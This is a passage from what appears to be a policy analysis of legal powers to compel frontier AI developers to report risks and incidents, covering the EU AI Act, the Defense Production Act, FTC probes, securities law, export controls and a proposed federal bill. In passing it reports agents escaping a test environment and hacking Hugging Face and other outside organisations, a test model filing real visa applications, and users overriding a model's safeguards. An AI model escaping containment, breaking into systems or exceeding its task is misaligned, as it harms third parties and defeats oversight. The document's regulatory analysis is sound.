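The Commission therefore has a good case over Sol and a weaker one over a model that has no released relative. Under its theory about market impact, the escape would apparently not have been reportable if the same agents had broken into a company with no European customers, even though it would have been just as alarming. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

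A developer that uses an unreleased model for internal work, rather than only testing it, has a weaker case for not reporting it. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission says that the Act's exception for purely internal use doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. But that statement concerns models built into a system that the provider has put into service, and a company whose engineers all work in San Francisco could argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU. California's internal-use summaries avoid this problem because SB 53 expressly mentions internal use.

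### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in early September that the Commission had sent unnamed developers its first requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

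By mid-October the recipients of the AI Office's requests included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and then used its formal power. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In this small test of voluntary disclosure, the companies chose what to hand over, and the regulator still didn't have what it needed.

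Both companies have since replied, and the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said officials wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU, which matters for the theory about market impact. The sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission may find that easier to prove than a late report, particularly against OpenAI, which did report the Hugging Face breach.

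The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. The Hugging Face breach happened in July, and the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August, so the companies could argue that it can't punish the earlier conduct. That argument wouldn't protect them if they gave misleading answers in October. They could also challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may then decide what the testing exemption means.

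### How quickly the EU can act, and how firmly

Only the EU's legislature could create such a duty for the whole bloc. The Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree to it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes enforcement as shared between the Commission and member states. However, the Act gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models, so a frontier developer deals with one regulator instead of 27.

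The EU process is slow. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and could not fine a frontier developer until more than five years later. SB 53's duties began less than a year after the bill was introduced. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, though the fastest-moving developers will probably have retired most of theirs by then.

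In return, the EU can demand more than any of the three states. It can require tests, unredacted documents and access to the model. A company that refuses could be fined in proportion to its size or eventually lose access to a market of about 450 million people. The main uncertainty is whether these powers extend to models that never reach that market.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU in an open letter for a two-year pause that would have covered the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the duties began on time. A year later the legislature passed amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its preamble says that late technical standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Those complaints were mainly about high-risk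 systems, such as AI used in regulated products. The amended law keeps the 10^25 presumption and all four duties in Articles 51 and 55.

Repealing those duties would take another agreement between the Parliament and the Council, so they are harder to undo than an American executive order. But the Commission could weaken them without a vote in Parliament. It can raise the compute threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and there are good technical reasons to update the figure from time to time. It could also accept a narrow reading of "serious incident" or send fewer requests. Companies that wanted lighter rules would have good reason to lobby for these changes.

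## The Defense Production Act as a basis for reporting orders

The US federal government imposed a reporting duty on frontier developers well before the EU or any state did. In January 2024 the Biden administration began demanding information about the most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. It could act quickly, without a new law, because Congress had granted the power decades earlier. But the duty rested on one president's order, and it ended within a year.

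### What the Act lets a president demand

Congress passed the Act in 1950 with seven parts, called titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Three remain:

- Title I lets the president order companies to put certain contracts ahead of others, and allocate materials, services and facilities, to promote national defence.
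- Title III lets the president pay for production through subsidies, purchases and loans.
- Title VII contains general provisions, including section 705, the power to demand information.

Under section 705 the president may, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", obtain information from any person, require reports and records, inspect books and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforcing or administering the Act. Congress specified that this authority covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure no other agency already has adequate data.

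Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government may not publish what it receives unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who deliberately leaks the information faces the same penalties.

Presidents have mostly used this power to survey industries that the armed forces depend on. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes several surveys by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. One, in 2018, covered the suppliers of the C-17 military transport aircraft, and more than ten pages of the report dealt with their spending on physical and cyber security. BIS had last assessed the American AI industry in 1994. It still carries out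 industrial surveys, and in November 2026 Newsroom America listed a new one, of about 500 manufacturers, among its stories on the Act.

### The 2023 order and the first demands

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. The department also had to collect reports from anyone with a large computing cluster, stating its location and computing power. Officials could use the cluster reports to see who was able to train a frontier model, even if they had not announced one.

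The order cited the Act without naming a section. Bullock and colleagues infer that it relied on section 705, because the order and that section both refer to "information", "reports" and "records".

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said that companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model and share the safety results. The public learned little else, and six months later Bullock and colleagues knew of no published rule or notice setting out what companies had to report. The government could have published its questions even though the Act gave companies good grounds to keep their answers secret.

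### The rule that Commerce proposed

In September 2024 BIS proposed turning its one-off survey into a standing duty. The draft rule, in the Federal Register (2024), covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone else located in the United States. They would have had to report if they were doing either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations;
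- acquiring, building or possessing a computing cluster with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster at that limit would need about 100,000 chips of the kind Meta used to train Llama 3.1. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the second threshold applied roughly to those who could train a reportable model within a month. The order had set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which BIS planned to survey separately.

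Unlike California's law, the draft had no revenue test, so a university that used enough computation would have had to report. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that complying would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year.

The process had four steps.

1. Each quarter, the company would email BIS a notice of its reportable activities, including any planned for the next six months.
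2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If BIS only wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days.
4. A company that stopped this work would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing to report, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

A company planning a large training run for September would have had to mention it in the notice due on 15 April. If BIS had sent its questions by the end of April, it would have had answers by the end of May, more than three months before training began. California's model report is due only when the developer releases the model.

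The questions had to cover the company's training plans, how it protected training from attack, who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them. They also had to cover the results of any red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. BIS particularly wanted tests of whether a model could help someone obtain biological weapons, exploit software vulnerabilities, influence events or copy itself. It could also ask about anything else related to safety, reliability or national security.

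Because the duty applied to training, a developer could not avoid it by keeping a model inside the company. This is an advantage over the EU's AI Act, whose application to unreleased models is in dispute. But the draft did not require incident reports. If a model had escaped from a test environment in the first week of a quarter, BIS might not have heard about it for months.

The draft also didn't require anyone to run a test. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help make a pathogen could truthfully have answered that it had no results. Officials would still have known that it hadn't checked, which customers usually can't tell.

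BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024 but never issued a final rule, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Section 705 was still law, but no order now required the Commerce Department to use it on AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 operations. If that is right, the order ended before any released model had crossed its main threshold.

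A final rule might have lasted longer. Repealing a regulation usually takes another round of public comment, and BIS had cited both the Act and the order as authority for the rule, so the order was not its only legal basis. But the Trump administration could still have stopped sending companies questions, which would have left them with little to report beyond their quarterly notices.

### Whether section 705 covers AI safety

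No court ruled on section 4.2 before Trump revoked the order, so its legality is still open.

The argument for the order starts with the Act's definition of "national defense", which Congress has repeatedly widened. It now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. Bullock and colleagues think the order probably met the requirements of section 705. That section doesn't require a national emergency, which answers the critics who said that AI was not one.

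In its Federal Register proposal, BIS was careful to connect its questions to the defence industry. Manufacturers were already using AI models in military aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply such models, whether the models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS added that foreign adversaries and terrorists might use the models to develop weapons, and that the defence industry had to prepare for this.

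These reasons support some questions better than others. An army that wants to use a model needs to know whether it is reliable and whether anyone could tamper with it. A finding that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen is much less useful to an army. To justify asking about that, BIS had to rely on homeland security, and the connection to industrial production was weaker. A court could have upheld the questions about reliability and security but rejected some of those about misuse.

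Critics objected that the Act is meant to promote production and that the administration was using it to impose restrictions. Bullock and colleagues answer that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as machining its parts. Their answer holds for a duty that only requires reports, because a company that had answered every question could still release its model. The objection would be much stronger if officials used the answers to block releases.

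The objection that the duty had no end date is harder to dismiss. Earlier surveys captured an industry at one moment, whereas the order required reports "on an ongoing basis". When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H.W. Bush said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". Bullock and colleagues note that his remark isn't legally binding, but they accept that Biden's use of the section was unusual and raised concerns about executive overreach. But section 705 lets the president require "reports" and "the keeping of such records", and neither phrase suggests that a company has to report only once.

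Another objection is that section 705 seems an unlikely place for Congress to have put the foundation of a system for overseeing AI. It is an administrative provision, which helps a president find out, for example, which factories need a subsidy under Title III. The Supreme Court said in 2001 that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it doesn't make fundamental changes through vague or minor provisions. But a quarterly email from at most 15 companies, followed by some questions, is a fairly small change.

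Some of the opposition concerns the Act as a whole. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises administrations of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". The broad definition that makes a reporting order lawful also gives presidents a great deal of power over the rest of the economy, so someone could want frontier developers to report their risks but oppose using this Act to require it.

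### How two Supreme Court doctrines would apply

A challenger today would probably invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to change how the whole country generated its electricity.

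AI is certainly important enough for the major questions doctrine to apply, but a court would also have to consider how much the rule itself did. It would have required 5,000 hours of work a year from a handful of rich companies, without preventing them from doing anything. Even if the doctrine applied, section 705 expressly authorises the president to require reports. The government would have a much weaker case if it used the same section to license models or make companies run particular tests, because the section mentions neither. It is also unclear how far the doctrine limits a president's own orders, and federal appeals courts disagreed about this in cases on a vaccination requirement for government contractors.

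The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* also makes the government's position less secure. For 40 years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. When BIS published its proposal 11 weeks later, it could no longer count on judges to defer to its view of what administering the Act involved.

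But the Court also recognised that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a choice to the executive, and that judges then decide only the limits of that choice. The phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" looks like a grant of such discretion. A president would therefore keep considerable freedom over which facts to collect, but a court would decide independently whether collecting them had enough to do with national defence.

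A single survey of frontier developers would probably survive a legal challenge. A permanent quarterly reporting duty is defensible but less certain to survive, because it has no close precedent. Even if the Act authorized the order, a company could also argue that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment.

### The threat to use Title I against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic for a purpose unrelated to reporting. It wanted the company to allow any lawful use of its Claude models, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials warned that they could use Title I to compel the company to supply the models on the Pentagon's terms. They then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

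Section 705 lets the government order a company to disclose what it knows, while Title I lets it tell a company whom to supply first. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the government used Title I to make manufacturers produce masks and ventilators on its timetable. Bullock and colleagues point out that current regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and that lawyers are unsure whether Title I itself could require a company to make such a product. A version of Claude without its usual restrictions might count as one. A court could therefore reject the Pentagon's use of Title I without casting doubt on section 705.

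The two powers are still connected in practice, because the same government holds both. BIS wrote in 2024 that the government had to be ready to ensure that AI models were "available to the defense industrial base", and that it needed companies' reports to decide whether to act. After the threat to Anthropic, a developer might worry that if it reported frankly what its model can do, the government would order it to hand the model over. To encourage candor, a president could promise not to use the reports for that purpose, but the promise wouldn't bind the next president.

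### Repeated short renewals

The Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recently Congress has done so for only a few months at a time. Congress let the Act lapse in October and November 2025, then extended it to 30 January 2026. In December 2025 it extended the Act again, to 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law enacted on 2 September 2026 included the next extension, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) replaces 30 September with 11 December 2026 and makes no other change to the Act. Section 705 was therefore still in force on 5 December 2026, with its wording unchanged, but had six days left unless Congress acted again.

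A longer renewal is possible. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would amend the Act and extend it by five years. Congress had not enacted the bill by September, when it extended the Act by only ten weeks. Some members also wanted to narrow the Act. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would generally have stopped a president from using Title I to control the civilian distribution of any material for more than a year.

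The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list section 705 among the provisions exempt from expiry. If BIS's rule had been in force in 2025, companies would have owed a quarterly notice on 15 October, during the lapse, and any of them could have argued that the government had no power to demand it.

Section 708, one of the exempt provisions, could also help with the collective-action problem. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for the national defence, and gives companies that act under them a defence against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that frontier developers could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities or agree on common safety standards. Such an agreement might be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would need a penalty for companies that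 leave.

### What a president could do with section 705 now

A president can impose a reporting duty under section 705 without a vote in Congress, as long as the Act is in force. BIS sent its first survey 88 days after Biden signed his order, whereas California's duties under SB 53 began almost a year after the bill was introduced. A standing rule takes much longer than a survey. BIS needed more than ten months to publish its draft and hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office.

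The Defense Production Act gives officials more access to a company than California's law does. They can ask about models in training, take testimony under oath and inspect a data centre. But they can't readily publish what they learn, so customers and outside researchers would gain little. Secrecy may also make developers more candid, because they can report a bad result without losing customers over it.

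The penalties are weak for companies this rich. The maximum fine is $10,000, one per cent of California's maximum. An executive would take the possibility of prison more seriously, but prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal to comply was wilful. Officials could also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and a company that defied the court would risk further penalties for contempt.

The main weakness is that the duty can easily end. The next president can revoke the order, as Trump did, and Congress can end the underlying power by failing to renew the Act. Section 705 is therefore better suited to a single urgent survey, or to collecting information while Congress writes a statute, than to a duty meant to last for years.

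## Other existing US powers that can extract risk information

If section 705 lapses, federal officials will still have other ways to get risk information from a frontier developer. Congress created these powers to protect consumers and investors, govern federal purchasing and keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, so they cover AI risks only when those risks relate to one of these purposes, and many worrying test results do not. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) notes that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to make it public unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule.

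### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can demand information in two main ways.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions for an industry study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. That study was about competition, but the agency could also ask the same companies how they test for dangerous capabilities. It generally publishes a report afterwards, though Claims Journal (2025) notes that this can take years. By then the models in the study may be obsolete, so section 6(b) is better for learning how the industry works than for detecting a particular danger.

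The FTC can also issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, when it is investigating a possible violation. It sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as part of a probe that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The marketing material matters because, in a deception case, the FTC compares what a company told customers with what it knew. Hiding a known security weakness or making an inaccurate claim about a safeguard could count as deception.

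Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had also sent such demands to people at other AI companies but didn't name them, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

Bullock and colleagues suggested in a 2024 survey of existing powers that officials might use the FTC's authority to track frontier models but probably not to license them, and this has proved correct so far. The FTC can obtain internal test results that customers would never see. But it must connect them to a practice that misleads or injures consumers, which is hard for a model that has no customers yet. A developer can also reduce its legal exposure by claiming less about safety.

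The public may learn little from the probe, because the FTC must generally keep the documents confidential unless it brings a case. If the FTC wins or settles a case, it can impose long-lasting duties on the company. Its 2012 order against Facebook, for example, required outside privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. A similar order against a frontier developer could require safety assessments, but it would bind only that developer.

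### What investors are entitled to know

Anthropic took on a new set of reporting duties when it listed its shares in November 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, had complained that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed less than listed companies, because a 2012 law let them raise vast sums without public filings. Anthropic already couldn't lie to the people who bought its shares privately. The listing added three things:

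- a prospectus describing the main risks to the business, with liability to buyers if it is materially misleading, even if the company was not careless;
- annual and quarterly reports, which must keep the description of those risks up to date;
- a public filing within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning important to investors.

A Form 8-K report of a material cybersecurity incident must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. If Anthropic decided on a Thursday that a theft of model weights was material, it would have to file by the following Wednesday. The deadline runs from that decision rather than from the discovery of the theft, but the company may not unreasonably delay deciding.

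However, the rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If a listed developer's agents broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the developer might not have to file.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It also warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, as Curi reported. These warnings help investors decide whether to buy the shares. But an official preparing to respond to a biological attack needs to know what the models can do and how well the safeguards work, and a company can accurately describe the risk to its shares without publishing either.

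Investors' interests differ from the public's partly because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion finds a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help to cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but shareholders' expected loss is at most $100 million, or 0.01 per cent of the company's value. A court would also consider how severe the event could be, but the developer could reasonably argue that investors would ignore such a small figure. By contrast, an outage that harms no one but drives away a large customer could easily be material.

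Securities law may require less disclosure from Google or Meta than from a smaller rival that had the same accident, because a $1 billion loss would worry shareholders much more at a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion than at one with $400 billion. A private company has no such filing duty. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing by June 2026 (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*), but the public can't read a confidential draft until the company publishes it.

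Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission to require companies to file promptly after a material AI incident, which could include a systemic model failure or an important change to safety guardrails. This would close the gap over Hugging Face if the commission worded the trigger broadly enough. But they deliberately base the duty on what matters to investors rather than what a model can do, and they argue that stories of a runaway superintelligence don't belong in company filings. Companies therefore wouldn't have to report a dangerous test result that had no effect on earnings.

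### Conditions on government contracts

A federal agency that buys an AI model can require the seller to hand over test results, run new tests and report incidents. A company that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agencies would struggle to do that without evidence from the developer, so they have a good reason to require it.

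The evidence goes to the buyer, though, and concerns only the model it is buying. The seller may have a more dangerous model that it isn't selling.

The Trump administration has also used its buying power mainly to gain control over how it uses AI, rather than to get information about risk. The law firm HSF Kramer describes proposed contract terms that would let the government use the AI tools it buys however it chooses. The administration also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's restrictions on use.

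### Export controls and emergency powers

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company exports certain goods, software or data. It can impose the requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, without first making a general rule. Officials can then ask the applicant for information and withhold the licence until they are satisfied. They generally keep what they receive confidential.

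In June 2026 the department applied export controls to frontier AI models for the first time. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable 5 before releasing it and had worked with officials to reduce the risks. Reports then emerged that users could override its safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to prevent any foreign national from using the model, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign nationals from Americans, so it cut off access for everyone.

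The controls also covered Mythos 5. On 26 June the government restored access to that model for a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had negotiated instead of going to court. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government.

Officials who can shut down a product are likely to get answers to their questions, but shutting down a product to get information is disruptive. The power also depends on foreign access, so a developer could largely avoid it by letting only American engineers use a dangerous model, inside the United States.

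The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a similar limit. Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the Act lets him restrict transactions involving foreign interests and demand sworn reports about them. President Biden relied on it in 2023 for a plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. Such reports could show that a foreign developer was renting chips, but not what an American developer had found in its own tests.

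### The June 2026 order and the framework nobody can read

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of models before release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he was due to sign a more ambitious version on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

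The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a three-part process.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking skills.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
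3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can find and fix their weaknesses early.

Testing a model directly has an advantage over reading a report, because officials don't have to trust the developer's choice of tests. But the order defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could fall outside it.

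The order also creates no duty for companies and doesn't rely on section 705 or any other specific power to compel them. It expressly rules out reading its provisions on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Earlier agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had a similar weakness, since they didn't include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency.

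Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Unless the framework is published, companies outside the process can't prepare for its rules and voters can't judge them.

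### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, bases the critics' case on the sequence of events. The president disclaimed licensing on 2 June, but on 12 June his administration forced Anthropic's models off the market. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that a president could use unpublished rules to hold back a company he disliked or give a political ally early access to a model.

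The administration defends the order mostly on security grounds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to strengthen cyber defences while keeping the country ahead in AI. BGR, a lobbying firm, calls the voluntary framework "a workable starting point" and stresses that the order imposes no new mandatory regulation. Officials also have a sensible reason to classify the tests themselves, because a published list could help developers train their models to pass and would show attackers what officials worry about. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who must submit a model, how long a review takes or how a company can appeal.

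The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) takes a middle position, describing the order as voluntary in form but noting how much government apparatus it creates. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He objects to using that power without public rules or a clear way to challenge it in court.

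The critics are mostly right about the effect, because OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its product within hours and had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. But Anthropic's case doesn't show that the government punished a company for refusing a review, since Anthropic had shared its model in advance. The lesson for other developers is that sharing a model may not be enough and that waiting for approval is safer. The experience of two companies in one summer is also weak evidence that a settled system exists.

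Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the June order but said the administration had needed to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year" (O'Brien, 2026). His criticism is only partly fair, because Biden's order required reports on a wider range of dangers than the June order but did not create a review before release.

### An incident duty announced by press statement

The administration went further in October. Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

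On 9 October the leaders of the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". The full statement, printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), names no statute, penalty or means of enforcement, and doesn't define an incident.

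A week later the task force formally adopted its charter, starting a 120-day period that ends in February 2027. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, but the leaders assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a system through which laboratories would report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The next day NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

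Informal pressure is fast. The task force issued its demand to the whole industry on the day Anthropic contacted it, whereas SB 53 took almost nine months to pass. Informal pressure can also apply to events that a statute would miss, since 20 unprocessed visa forms would be hard to fit into California's definition of a critical safety incident. It can produce some public information too. The task force told Anthropic to be open with the public, and the company published an account that evening, though without details of the other government agencies involved.

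But companies don't know which events to report, how soon "immediately" is, whether officials will keep their answers secret, or what will happen if they refuse. The treatment of Anthropic may also discourage other developers from reporting. After Anthropic came forward voluntarily, the task force publicly described its models' conduct as "fraudulent", and five days later the FTC sent its demand for documents. The FTC's probe was already under way, so the report probably did not cause the demand. Still, the FTC's chair helps to lead the task force, and another developer might decide it is safer to say nothing. A safe harbour could reassure developers, but a statement from the task force can't bind the courts or the states.

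### How these powers answer the five questions

| | Who can impose it? | How fast? | What can it demand? | What happens on refusal? | How easily undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC demand | The FTC | Weeks | Documents, written answers, testimony | Court order, then contempt | The FTC can drop the probe |
| Securities disclosure | Congress and the securities regulator | Four business days for a material cyber incident | Facts important to investors | Penalties and investor lawsuits | New rule or statute |
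| Contract condition | The agency buying the model | When the parties sign | Whatever the seller accepts, including new tests | Lost business | New terms in the next contract |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | 90 minutes in June 2026 | Information for a licence | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful violation | The department can lift them at any time |
| June 2026 framework | The president | 60 days to design | Access to a model for up to 30 days | No legal penalty | The next president can revoke the order |

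The fastest powers are also the easiest to withdraw, and they make little information public. Securities law is the most durable and makes the most information public, but it covers only dangers that threaten the share price. A president could combine several of these powers, for instance by asking for early access to a model while holding export controls in reserve, and so obtain nearly everything a reporting statute could require. The developer's obligations would then depend on who held office and could change from one model to the next.

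## Bills in Congress and the future of state law

Several bills before Congress in December 2026 would replace these shifting federal powers with a statute written for frontier AI, but none has become law. For more than a year, the main obstacle has been a dispute over state laws, which AI companies and their allies want Congress to override. Supporters of regulation have asked for a federal reporting duty in return.

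### What a federal statute could add

A new statute could create a reporting duty that lasts until Congress repeals it, whereas section 705 of the Defense Production Act lapses on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. The statute could also name one regulator to receive every report and set a penalty large enough to matter to a rich company.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House task force has already announced that frontier developers have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A statute could define who qualifies as an auditor and fine developers that don't hire one.

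Congress, unlike a president or agency acting alone, can also protect a company's report from use in lawsuits under state law and replace the states' reporting rules with one national rule.

A federal duty would add relatively few new companies, because New York's law will soon require most large developers with American customers to report. The bigger gain would be having federal officials read the reports, since they have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers and can judge some findings that a state emergency office can't.

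### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two cosponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the same day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. Any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to submit model reports and incident reports. "Large" and "very large" developers, defined by their revenue and spending on AI, would have further duties.

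The FRONTIER Act defines an incident more broadly than California's law does. California requires developers to report stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, but the Act would require a report of any unauthorised access to the weights. It would also require a report of any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but it would probably cover the July incident in which OpenAI agents left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. After that breach, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's cosponsors, sought to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

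Most violations would be fined up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million, and one that hid it for a year could owe $365 million. In the two-developer game, this means the fine F grows the longer a company stays silent, which partly makes up for a low chance of getting caught.

Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks, as in Illinois. If they redacted a published document, they would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. But the text is inconsistent about audit reports, because another clause gives officials access only to a redacted copy.

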